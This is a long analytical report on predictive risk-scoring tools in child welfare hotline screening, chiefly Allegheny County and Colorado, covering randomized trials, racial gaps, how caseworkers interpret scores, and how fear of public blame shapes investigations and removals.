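The size of the gap also depends on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the screen's "high" label began there, and because the rule would then lead to about as many investigations as staff decisions did. The second reason doesn't hold in the new data, where the published totals imply that 59 percent of the Black and White children would be investigated under the rule, while 47 percent were investigated under staff decisions. A cut-off of 15 also produced the second-widest gap of the cut-offs they tried from 10 to 20. If the county investigated only the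 children flagged for a default investigation, the gap in the new data would be 11.7 points, much less than 17.9 but still wider than under staff decisions.

These figures do not account for how much danger the children were in, so a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. If reported Black children were in more danger on average, equal rates would leave some of them without a visit they needed. The earlier finding that Allegheny's screeners investigated Black children more often than White children at the same risk suggests that at least part of the gap was unwarranted. The score-only comparison does not show how much of the portion staff removed was unwarranted.

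Staff narrowed the gap even though, in the original data, they closed reports on a smaller share of the Black children whom the rule would have flagged for investigation (about 31 percent) than of the White children (about 35 percent). Because the rule flagged a larger share of Black children, these closures covered 22 percent of all reported Black children and 18 percent of all reported White children. Staff also investigated some children of both groups whom the rule would not have flagged, and more of these were White.

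Six screeners and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public agencies and too low if they had none. Black families have more such history on average, so correcting for it case by case would shrink the racial gap even if nobody was thinking about race. Five screeners did think about race and said they allowed for bias in who gets reported. One of them, handling a report on a 15-year-old with severely damaged teeth, believed that the dentist had gone years without reporting the problem because the boy was White.

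This explanation is plausible, but the interviews took place in July 2021, at least three years after the decisions they were supposed to explain. Four of the nine screeners had held the job for three years or less.

Seeing a score can also help workers correct errors in their own judgment. In the Colorado trial, the racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children shrank when workers could see the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

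### What screeners know about the tool

Kawakami and colleagues drew on the same visits to the county office, so their interviews are not a second, independent set. They spent about 37 hours watching and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a score, and saw supervisors make 14 decisions.

Most of these workers knew little about how the tool worked, even after using it for up to five years. One screener asked the interviewer what went into the score. The county publishes the model's documentation online but deliberately tells its staff little, because it fears they will adjust the inputs to get the score they want. Staff experimented anyway by guessing scores before running the tool, comparing notes with each other, and running the same report with and without a particular relative.

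Workers learned a good deal about the score this way, but some of what they concluded was wrong. Many believed that more people on a report meant a higher score. The model did add points for more parents and alleged perpetrators, but it subtracted points for more children. One screener told the researchers that the current allegation made no difference to the score, then added allegations of neglect and drug use to an existing file and watched the score go up. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, which made the tool seem unreliable.

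Staff use their beliefs about what drives a score to decide when to discount it. A supervisor who thinks a score of 19 comes from the father's old convictions will set it aside if the father has left the home. If the points came from something else, the supervisor has corrected for the wrong thing. The screen doesn't show what produced the score, so the supervisor can't check.

Screeners wanted to see the main factors behind each score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of factors could have exposed the zeros in 2016, or could have led staff to think they no longer needed to open the file. If staff had stopped opening it, they would have missed more of the understated scores.

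All four supervisors and some screeners said the tool helped when they were undecided. One screener valued it for reports of a dirty house, where it was hard to tell a real risk from a personal judgment about housekeeping. Another hated it and thought it should have no role. Staff generally disregarded scores between 10 and 14, which were the least useful. Some staff went along with high scores against their own judgment because they felt pressure not to override too often.

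Workers' accounts of their own decisions are not always reliable. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation. During the same visit, a researcher watched that screener switch from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a score that was high but still too low to trigger the default.

### Recorded discussions in Colorado

Better evidence on this point comes from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discuss each report. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 meetings that covered 207 reports.

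The tool there also predicts removal within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. Unlike Allegheny's, it ignores the current allegation and the parents' criminal records, and it has no score that triggers a default. The teams looked at the score only after they had discussed the report and reached a view. This kept the score from influencing their first judgment, but it also gave them a view to defend.

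When the score matched the team's decision, workers noted it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated workers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what to do with it. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which might have helped, but the teams never discussed it.

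Caseworkers spent the longest discussing scores that surprised them, and they mostly talked about what was wrong with the tool. They said that it lacked context and gave too much weight to old history and to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking. They closed one report with a score of 19 because the agency had already looked into the parents' past drug use. Some of their reasoning was sound, since the tool had no data on a recent divorce or a new stepfather. But they were also guessing at how the tool worked, and expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score although the tool did not use criminal records.

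A score changed the decision only twice, and both times the team moved from closing the report to investigating. In one case, a child had cuts that might have been scratches, and the team took the uncertainty seriously because of a score of 16. The other case was an allegation of sexual abuse involving a child who already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling the open report and proposed a single investigation.

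Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether reports with higher scores were more likely to lead to an investigation, and found no significant link. Their estimate is too imprecise to settle much, because the published coefficient and standard error are compatible with a ten-point rise in the score cutting the odds of an investigation by about 60 percent or raising them by about 80 percent. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a score. Workers who never looked at it would still tend to investigate high-scoring families if their decisions and the score depended on the same facts. The transcripts are stronger evidence than the regression, although the tool was new and the workers knew that researchers were recording them.

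Workers elsewhere have responded more to the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors received a score with the usual records, foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Allegheny's investigations also shifted towards high-scoring referrals after 2016. Allegheny's default could explain why its staff responded more than the Douglas County teams, but the counties differ in too many other ways to be sure.

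### When review can catch an error

Review is most likely to help when a worker knows a fact about the family that the model lacks, and it is obvious how that fact should change the decision. Kawakami and colleagues describe a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of a child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who was not in the model's data, so staff sent an investigator.

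Errors that staff and the model share are harder to catch. The model learned from removals that followed decisions by earlier screeners and investigators. If those officials tended to mistake poverty for neglect, the model would give poor families high scores, and a screener with the same tendency would take the score as confirmation. The Douglas County teams never challenged a score they agreed with, so they would have missed an error of this kind.

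Staff also need to find out when they were wrong, and they rarely do. Suppose a screener recommends closing a high-scoring report and the supervisor agrees. The screener hears nothing more if the child is safe, or if someone hurts the child and nobody calls the hotline. If somebody does call, a colleague may answer. At the rate given earlier, roughly one removal within three months for every 56 closed reports, a screener who helped to close 280 reports could expect about five removals, but would have no reliable way of learning which children were removed. Kawakami and colleagues found that feedback on outcomes was still scarce in 2021, and they recommend that agencies provide it.

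The county holds the removal records and could share them with screeners. But if screeners heard only about removals, they would gradually learn to predict removals, as the model does. They would then agree with the model more often and be less useful as a check on it. Feedback would need to include other information, such as hospital injuries or what the investigator found in the home.

Workers reviewing a score are least able to catch the error of choosing removal as the target. In the earlier invented example, a child in Group 2 gets a higher score than an equally endangered child in Group 1. The score correctly forecasts removal, every entry in the file may be true, and no fact about the family is missing. A screener looking at a single report can't see that an equally endangered child in the other group would get a different score.

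Many of Allegheny's staff doubt the score's target, which is removal from the home. Four screeners and a supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that removal was a poor stand-in for abuse or neglect, and one screener pointed out that the agency's own involvement makes removal more likely. But they can't tell from this whether a particular score of 19 should be 15. They can either ignore the score and lose any information it contains about danger, or use it with the error included.

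Workers mostly ask whether the child is safe now, which is not what the score predicts. They want to know if there is food in the fridge, if the parent is drunk, and who else is in the house. The accuracy figures don't account for this. If a screener closes a report on a child who is safe, and a court removes that child 20 months later for an unrelated reason, Cheng and colleagues' measure counts the screener's decision as a mistake.

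## What agencies are rewarded and blamed for

On 27 November 2023, first responders in Louisville, Kentucky, found an eight-year-old girl who weighed 22 pounds and had nearly died of neglect. A year earlier, someone worried about her past infections and poor hygiene had reported the family to the state's child protection staff, who closed the report without investigating. *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl* (Ladd, 2026) describes the case for the news site Kentucky Lantern.

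If staff had instead sent investigators to a thousand families on similar calls and found little wrong in most of the homes, newspapers would not have reported it. The families would have been frightened and lost privacy, and probably no public body would have measured the harm. Screeners and supervisors who doubt a score know that wrongly dismissing a call is more likely to make the news than investigating a family unnecessarily.

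### When a visit is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a reported child is in danger, b the cost of missing a child who is, and c the cost of a needless investigation. Closing the report has an expected cost of p × b. Investigating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, assuming that a visit protects a child who is in danger. Investigating is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (b + c)

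If missing an endangered child is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1 / (9 + 1), or 10 percent. But if the agency bears all of b, through headlines, lawsuits and dismissals, and only a fifth of c, because families bear the rest, its own threshold is 0.2 / (9 + 0.2), or about 2.2 percent. The table applies both thresholds to 1,000 invented reports.

| Reports | Chance of danger | Children in danger | Visit at the 10% threshold? | Visit at the 2.2% threshold? |
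|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 150 | 20% | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| 300 | 5% | 15 | No | Yes |
| 500 | 1% | 5 | No | No |

At the lower threshold, investigators visit 300 more families. They find 15 more children in danger and investigate 285 families needlessly. If a needless investigation counts as one unit of harm, the extra visits prevent 135 units and cause 285. The agency bears only 57 of those 285 units, so the visits look worthwhile to it. If a scandal then doubled the weight the agency gave to a missed child, its threshold would fall to 1.1 percent, almost low enough to include the remaining 500 families.

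*Government Reactions to Tragedy* (Heath 2023) uses a similar rule for removals. An official removes a child when p exceeds a / b, where a is the harm that removal does to the child and family even when the danger is real. Heath multiplies a / b by a factor that equals 1 if the official weighs harms as society would, and is less than 1 if the official gives too much weight to maltreatment. Guilt, or fear of losing a job if the child dies, could lower the factor, while paperwork and painful conversations with parents could raise it.

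There are no agreed figures for b and c, so a distorted threshold is hard to recognise. Someone who thinks that missing an endangered child is 50 times as bad as a needless visit would choose a threshold of about 2 percent even after counting every harm in full. A high rate of investigation therefore doesn't show that an agency is acting out of fear of blame. Better evidence would come from an event that changes the blame an agency faces while the danger to children stays much the same.

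### When a death reaches the front page

In January 2006, seven-year-old Nixzmary Brown was found beaten to death in Brooklyn. New York City's child protection agency had investigated her family after hotline calls and left her at home. The New York Post ran front-page stories about her nine days in a row. Removals rose from 1,944 in 2005 to 3,876 in 2006 and stayed at nearly twice the 2005 level for five years. Since 2011, more than 50 children known to the agency have died each year, and by Heath's account none of those deaths led to a similar increase in removals.

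Heath looked for the same pattern across the country by searching the archives of 108 local newspapers from 1999 to 2019 for months with unusually heavy coverage of child maltreatment deaths. The search found 60 such events in a sample of 44 states and 11 large counties. In the two years after an event, the rate at which agencies removed children under ten for the first time rose by 19 percent, compared with places that had no recent event. Heath detected no increase after deaths that received less coverage.

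Agencies deal with many deaths, so one more should barely change their estimate of how dangerous homes are, whoever reports it. Heath concludes that they respond mainly to scrutiny. But editors don't choose stories at random. In 58 percent of the stories, the child had died after the agency visited, and such a death may reveal a failure that others do not.

Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *Media Reports of Child Deaths and the Relationship to Foster Care Entries* (Yelderman, Wood and Summers, 2021) found that entries to foster care rose one to two months after an increase in articles about child deaths. NCCPR (2019), a group that campaigns against needless removals, recalls that a former head of the Illinois agency kept an "EKG chart" showing that removals jumped in any week when a child's death made a Chicago front page.

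In Heath's results, removals surprisingly rose most among children with the highest predicted risk of a new investigation and did not rise in the four lowest-risk tenths. Hospital stays for injury fell among children on Medicaid, by about one for every six extra removals. Some agencies may therefore have been leaving endangered children at home until a scandal moved their threshold for removal closer to the right level. But removals of Black children also rose more than those of White children at the same predicted risk, which better targeting does not explain. A general rise in removals also does not seem to prevent deaths. *Foster Care and Child Maltreatment Mortality Rates in the US* found no sign that states had fewer maltreatment deaths when they placed more children in foster care, though a comparison of states cannot show what placement does for any one child.

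How far this applies to the Allegheny tool is uncertain, because the county uses the score in hotline screening and most of the increase that Heath measured came after that stage. Investigators confirmed more allegations and removed more children among the families that screeners sent them. The study is good evidence that public blame affects removals, but weak evidence that it affects screening.

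### Too few investigators

An agency cannot keep lowering its threshold, because it runs out of staff. Suppose the county in the table can manage only 100 visits. If it chose families at random, it would expect to find seven of the 70 children in danger. With a perfect ranking, investigators would visit all 50 families in the top row and 50 from the next, and they would find 30. A good model or a good screener can move a county some way from seven towards 30. But even with the perfect ranking, 40 children would remain in danger, and the county could reach them only by making more visits. Another 100 visits would find 20 of them.

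A visit helps only if the county has something to offer, such as a place in a drug programme. Scandals do not reliably lead to more funding. Heath cites earlier research which found that scandals between 2002 and 2004 led to new legislation but no change in spending. New York, however, did provide $16 million for staff and training after Nixzmary Brown's death.

People who call the hotline have their own threshold for reporting. A teacher or nurse with a legal duty to report can face a penalty for staying silent and usually has legal protection if an honest report turns out to be mistaken. For callers, c is close to zero, so they have good reason to report even slight worries, and the hotline has to sort them. Erin Dalton, by then director of Allegheny's DHS, said in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022) that nobody should have to make 14,000 to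 16,000 screening decisions a year with such poor information.

A special committee of the Philadelphia City Council reported that the city removed 8.5 of every 1,000 children in 2017, three times New York's rate and four times Chicago's (*Special Committee on Child Separations in Philadelphia Report and Recommendations*, 2022). The committee argues that needless cases overload caseworkers and make them less able to find the few children in real danger. This is plausible, but the committee supports it only with individual cases, without measuring the effect.

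Overload also gives agencies a reason to close more reports. The blog Child Welfare Monitor notes that Kentucky said it adopted a new screening checklist to reduce the number of reports "incorrectly accepted for investigation". Kentucky now faces the complaint that it accepts too few. The state closes about half of its reports at screening, and Ladd (2026), in *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they’re at risk*, found that every year dozens of children die or nearly die after staff have closed an earlier report about them. The count alone doesn't show how many of these children a visit would have saved, or whether children in investigated families fare better.

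The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted on 8 October 2026, lists three common criticisms of the state's process: the screening criteria are narrower than the statute, repeated reports are not linked, and neglect screening does not distinguish neglect from poverty. Narrow criteria and unlinked reports leave children unprotected, while confusing poverty with neglect brings investigators to families who need money. The same office can make both kinds of mistake. A tool like Allegheny's would help with unlinked reports because it automatically counts a family's earlier ones. It would do little to stop poverty being mistaken for neglect if past removals reflected the same confusion.

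### Who answers for a decision

When an investigation goes badly for a family in Allegheny County, everyone involved can truthfully point to someone else. The developers built a model that predicts removal about as well as they said it would, and the county decided how to use it. County leaders can say that their staff make each decision. The screener only recommended a visit, and the supervisor left a default in place. The investigator went where the screening office sent them and did not see the score. The judge ruled on the investigator's evidence.

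The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each person by what they contributed and whether they knew, or should have known, what was likely to follow, rather than blaming whoever is in charge or the whole organisation. By that test, some responsibility in Allegheny is easy to assign, because the developers chose removal as the target and published its weaknesses, and county officials accepted that target and set the cut-offs. Responsibility is harder to assign for effects that nobody chose, such as a large family being labelled high-risk because one of several estimates happened to be too high.

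Blame often falls on the person closest to the event. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that human operators can protect an automated system's reputation in a similar way, by taking the blame for failures they had little control over. A supervisor in Allegheny could easily end up in that position, because the county's main assurance about the tool is that a person always decides.

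Front-line staff took the blame long before anyone scored families, though. A week after Nixzmary Brown's death, New York disciplined six workers and suspended three of them without pay. There was no algorithm to protect. (Some of the blame also went upwards, as members of the City Council called on the agency's director to resign.)

The score changes what is on file afterwards. In 2015, a screener who missed an old record could say that the file was long and time was short. Today, a supervisor who closes a report scoring 19 has to override a default and give written reasons, while one who follows the default doesn't have to give any. If the child dies, anyone reviewing the case can see the score and the supervisor's reasons. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), from the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF), lists "greater visibility and accountability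 for decisions" among the possible benefits of predictive models. But when the record mainly exposes decisions to close high-scoring reports, it makes the asymmetry of blame worse. The low-risk protocol has the opposite effect, because a supervisor who closes a report under that default can point to it later.

Families get much less of this visibility. Ho and Burke report that neither parents nor their lawyers are allowed to see the score. Robin Frank, the lawyer who later represented the Hackneys, said there was no way to prove what part the tool played in a case. A parent who cannot find out whether a score mattered can hardly complain about it, which helps the agency avoid blame for the harm done by needless investigations. Larimer County, Colorado, planned to show families their scores if it adopted its tool, and a manager there called withholding them unethical.

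### Adopting and dropping tools

*Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) is the usual source for how widely agencies use such tools. The researchers found that agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered predictive tools and that agencies in at least 11 states were using them. They searched news reports, agency documents and public records, and sent a questionnaire to the ACLU's 54 state and local affiliates, 47 of which replied.

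Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 survey. In December 2025, ACF held a meeting on the subject with 21 state and local agencies. According to StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, only four of the states represented had counties using the tools: California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania. That count doesn't cover the whole country, and Oregon's inclusion is doubtful because the state stopped using its screening tool in 2022. The survey and the 2025 article both list New York City as a user.

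Officials have cited weak predictions and racial equity as reasons for dropping tools. In 2017, Illinois abandoned a commercial program for reviewing open cases because "it didn't seem to be predicting much", as quoted by Samant and colleagues. Alaska, Louisiana, Ohio and Oklahoma later dropped it too. California gave up a proposed statewide model in 2019 after looking into its possible effects on racial equity, a spokesman told Ho and Burke. Oregon's tool, inspired by Allegheny's, ran from 2018 until June 2022, when officials said a new process would lead to better and more racially equitable decisions.

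Los Angeles County shut down one predictive programme, according to Saxena and Guha, but by April 2022 it was piloting another, which picked out the riskiest of the cases already under investigation. In the city of Lancaster, nearly half of the investigations that the pilot flagged in its first months involved Black children, who made up 22 percent of the city's children. Those figures don't account for who was already under investigation, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from the tool.

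Agencies made several of these decisions under public pressure. Los Angeles ran its pilot while facing an audit that followed widely reported child deaths. Oregon explored at least four more algorithms while a governor-appointed crisis board oversaw its agency, which was about to hire its eighth child welfare director in six years. Saxena and Guha argue that agencies turn to algorithms partly because critics attack them both for removing children and for failing to remove them. The timing is consistent with this, but an agency in crisis might also adopt a tool because it wants to make better decisions. The withdrawals suggest that agencies do not entirely ignore the harm of needless investigations, which also became a public issue once researchers and reporters quantified racial gaps.

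A risk score can expose an agency to a new kind of blame. In 2015 New Zealand's responsible minister, Anne Tolley, stopped a planned study that would have scored newborn babies and followed them without acting on the scores, to see whether the predictions came true. Officials would have had a list of children at high risk while some of them came to harm. CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, a page from a technology company, describes the country as still testing and simulating such models. Keeping them out of use has not solved the problem of missed children. *Tamariki are still no safer now than when Malachi died* (2026), by Aroturuki Tamariki, the country's official children's monitor, counts 24 more children killed by their carers since the death of Malachi Subecz, whose case had prompted an earlier review.

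In the United States, federal grants now encourage agencies to adopt predictive analytics. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) offered $6 million for ten three-year projects, with awards of $400,000 to $600,000. The uses it invites include screening hotline calls, flagging high-risk investigations and balancing staff workloads. ACF (2026) announced the programme with the aims of diverting low-risk families from the system and bringing high-risk cases to attention sooner.

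StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists the winners as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Ohio and Oklahoma are returning to predictive tools after each dropped an earlier one. Any state can also have the federal government pay half of certain costs of such tools, without competing for the money.

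The grant notice requires work on data, models, staff training, monitoring and evaluation. None of these activities adds investigators or services for families, so the projects can improve how agencies ration their attention but cannot increase the amount available. The notice also forbids spending the money on "DEI-related research" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as far as the law allows. It does not make clear whether this includes studies of racial gaps in screening. If it does, grantees would have trouble paying for the kind of evidence that officials in California and Oregon cited when they gave up their tools.

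Another federal programme rewards agencies for having fewer children in care. ACF (2026) is offering $7 million in prizes to states with the highest or most improved ratio of foster homes to children in foster care between October 2026 and September 2027. First place is worth $3 million. A state with 800 homes and 1,000 children could raise its ratio to one by recruiting 200 more homes, by helping 200 families enough that their children can safely stay at home, or by leaving 200 endangered children at home.

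### Incentives older than the tool

Agencies feared blame long before 2016, as the tool's defenders can point out. New York's removals doubled without a risk score, and Kentucky's hotline uses a checklist. The strong claim about incentives is that fear of blame, acting through the tool, leads to more needless investigations. For that to be true, the tool has to make the pressure stronger, spread it further or make it last longer.

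In Allegheny, the total number of investigations does not support the strong claim. The county investigated about the same share of neglect reports after the launch as before. In October 2019, it also widened its low-risk rule, which made closing the default for more families. An agency driven only by fear of missing a child would hardly have widened that rule.

The tool could still spread the pressure further. Before 2016, a death could affect screening only by alarming screeners individually, and some would have resisted. Now a single change to a cut-off alters the default for every later report, whether or not the screener is alarmed. Based on the original score bands, lowering the high-risk cut-off from 18 to 17 would bring another 5 percent of children into the high-risk group.

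The pressure could also have a longer-lasting effect through the training data. Suppose an agency normally removes 10 of every 100 investigated children with a certain kind of record. After a publicised death, a rise as large as the one Heath found would bring that to about 12. A model trained on those years would keep predicting 12 percent after the alarm had passed, and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. It is not established whether such a surge affected the years of data used to train Allegheny's models.

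The county could test whether the default itself makes the pressure stronger. Researchers would compare how often supervisors closed neglect reports in the months before and after a local death that dominated the news, at scores of 18 to 20 and at scores of 15 to 17. They would include only households with a child under 16, so that closing a report in the higher band always meant overriding the default. If closures fell by the same proportion in both bands, blame would be affecting supervisors' decisions much as it did before the tool. If closures fell much further at 18 to 20, the most likely reason would be that supervisors had become less willing to override the default under their own names.

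## What the tools have changed for children and families

Suppose the county investigates a family because of a score of 19, finds nothing wrong and leaves the parents badly frightened. The tool made that family worse off only if the county would otherwise have closed the report without investigating, and a screener working without the tool in 2015 might also have sent an investigator.

Claims about harm therefore depend on a comparison, and people who argue about these tools often have different comparisons in mind. Workers can decide without a score, or they can see the score and have some freedom to disagree with it, as they do in Allegheny and Colorado. Decisions could also follow the score automatically, which neither place has tried. Comparing workers' decisions with and without the score shows what the tool changed for families. Comparing the decisions of workers who have the score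 with those based on the score alone shows what the workers add. A critic who cites results for the score alone and a county that cites its workers' decisions can both be citing accurate numbers.

### The Colorado trial

The best evidence on workers with and without a score comes from a randomized trial by Grimon and Mills, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. When a household first appeared, the software randomly assigned its scores to be shown or hidden, and that assignment held for any later reports. Teams didn't have to look at the scores, but they wrote one down in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

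Vaithianathan's group, which built the tool, supplied the scores and the random assignments, but Grimon and Mills took the outcomes from independent hospital records. The table gives the results for 4,681 children, counting visits starting 30 days after the first report. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children, score hidden | Change with score available | p-value |
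|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Emergency that ordinary care might have prevented | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drug-related | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

The index that combines all six fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the difference between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not.

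The 21 percent fall in injuries is uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. All six kinds of visit became less common, but one visit can count as several kinds, so the six results are not independent evidence. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes before the trial, but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, the weakest being a 13 percent drop in visits of at least one kind, with a p-value of 0.10.

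Much of the improvement was among the children who were harmed most. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell from 1.5 percent to about 0.6 percent, or roughly 20 children. Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison, and a result that depends on 20 children could easily differ in another county.

There is little sign in the records that hospital visits fell because frightened parents were staying away. Total hospital contact did not fall significantly, and low-priority visits did not change detectably. For 11 percent of the children assigned to have scores shown, workers tried to look at the score but the system was unavailable. Those children fared about as well as the children whose scores were hidden, as one would expect if seeing the score made the difference.

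The trial has other weaknesses. Grimon and Mills left out about a third of the children who had been randomly assigned, in some cases because a coding error had overwritten the assignment. The two groups that remained looked alike on the characteristics they checked. The hospital records stop in June 2022, so they cover only a few months for children who entered the trial late. The trial was also far too small to show whether the score led courts to separate more families or fewer. If the tool had changed the removal rate by 15 percent, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

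### Better choices without obedience to the score

The county investigated about 30 percent of the children whether or not workers could see a score, and high-scoring children were no more likely to get a visit when workers could see the scores. However, workers chose different children to investigate within each range of scores. Among children whose reports the teams closed, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they were sent to see when the score was available, compared with 6 percent when it was not.

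Average harm across all children fell, so the visits probably protected some of the children who received them. If visits had no effect, choosing better which cases to investigate would only have shifted harm from the closed group to the investigated group, and the average would have stayed the same.

Grimon and Mills looked in the teams' notes for why the score helped teams that did not follow it. With the score available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time, and almost all of the benefit was in difficult reports, such as those where the notes recorded some uncertainty. Their explanation is that workers with the score did not have to piece together a long history, so they could pay more attention to the new allegation. They cannot rule out that the score helped partly by reminding workers to consider history at all, in which case a less accurate model might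 have helped nearly as much.

It is doubtful how far this applies to Allegheny. The Colorado teams discussed each report, had no default to override, and used a model that included no information about the current allegation. In Allegheny, one screener recommends a decision to a supervisor, who makes the final decision but has to override a default to close most of the highest-scoring reports.

The other Colorado trial, in Douglas County, adds little on this point. Grimon and Mills report that Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates there, but that the trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children. COVID-19 also disrupted the trial. Families were randomly assigned again each time they were reported, so the comparison group came to include more and more families whose scores workers had already seen. If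 each assignment gave a family an even chance of having its score shown, a family reported three times had a seven in eight chance of having it shown at least once.

### What the score alone would have done in Colorado

State law requires an investigation for some allegations and forbids it for others, so no team could have let the score decide whether to investigate. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the score had decided. They ranked the children whose scores had been hidden and assumed that the county had investigated the top 30 percent.

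For many children, the workers and this rule agree, and hospital records show what happened. When workers investigated a child the rule would have passed over, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have done just as well without the visit, which favours the rule. When the rule would have sent an investigator but the workers did not, Grimon and Mills tried a range of values for how much good the visit would do. Even with the assumption that favours the rule, workers with the score did slightly better than the rule unless a visit was assumed to do an implausible amount of good. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but handing the decision to the score would probably not have improved on letting workers use it.

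They also asked whether a default like Allegheny's would have helped. When scores were hidden, children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed went on to have almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. When scores were shown, the figure was only 0.1. A default investigation would thus have caught a good deal that unaided workers missed, and much less that workers with the score missed. (The p-value for the change is 0.07.)

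Estimating racial and income gaps requires fewer assumptions, because the scores determine which children the rule selects. If the score alone had decided whom to investigate, significantly more Hispanic and low-income children would have been investigated than when workers decided without it. Workers who had the score avoided most of that increase.

Among children in the trial with below-median scores, workers investigated Black children 60 percentage points more often than other children when scores were hidden, but at about the same rate when scores were shown. The data behind this result are very thin, because Black children made up under 4 percent of the trial and some groups in the comparison had as few as 23 children. Gaps in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, though none of those changes was statistically significant.

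### Racial gaps in Allegheny before and after

About half of Allegheny's reports involve a Black child, which gives it the large sample of Black children that Colorado lacks, but no one ran a randomised trial there. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026), two of whom built the tool, compared neglect reports from before and after August 2016. They examined whether the difference between Black and White families changed, not whether families overall fared better.

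Before the tool, the county investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller on average. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, it shrank from 6.4 points to 3.3. The change was largest for scores of 18 to 20, which the high-risk protocol covers, where a gap of about 9 points fell by 6.

The three-year average obscures a sharp drop in the overall gap in the year the tool arrived, followed by a rebound. The reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. Unless the mix of reports changed, the rebound must have come from lower-scoring reports, where staff have more discretion. The default for high scores seems to have had a more lasting effect on the gap than the advice given for lower scores.

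How much of the drop the tool caused depends on what would have happened without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the gap before 2016, but they note that it was already lower than usual in the last full quarter before the launch. Measured from that quarter, the tool appears to have had no effect. The county's outside evaluators looked only at the 19 months before the launch and reported that investigation rates were falling, and faster for Black children. If that decline would have continued, some of the later narrowing would have happened anyway. The longer record supports Rittenhouse and colleagues' reading, but the estimate of 3.3 points is less certain than its small standard error implies.

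Unwarranted disparity in screening also fell. It was roughly 9–10 points before the tool and 6–7 points after, so by this measure most of the unequal treatment remained.

### How the gap in removals closed

Before the tool, a report involving a Black child was about 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months. A comparison of reports from before and after suggests that the tool cut this gap by 1.9 points. Other reforms in those years could also have narrowed the gap, so Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a control group, since the county investigates all of them regardless of score. If a new policy on race had changed removals generally, the gap among abuse reports should have narrowed too.

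With that control, the estimated reduction is 1.7 points, or about half the earlier gap. The estimate is significant at the 10 percent level but not the usual 5 percent, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to nearly closing the gap.

A racial gap in removals can close because courts remove fewer Black children or because they remove more White children, and these changes have opposite effects on the families involved. The paper does not establish which happened. Its published coefficients add up to quite different results in two versions of the analysis. In the version without other controls, removals after neglect reports rose by about 0.5 points for White children and fell by about 1.4 points for Black children. In the version that Rittenhouse and colleagues prefer, removals rose by 2.0 points for White children and 0.2 points for Black children.

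The two versions disagree because the preferred one allows each calendar year to have its own removal rate. Only 2016 contains months both with and without the tool, so its estimate of how removals changed for everyone depends on that one year. The estimated change in the gap does not have this problem, and is about 1.8 or 1.9 points in both versions before the comparison with abuse reports.

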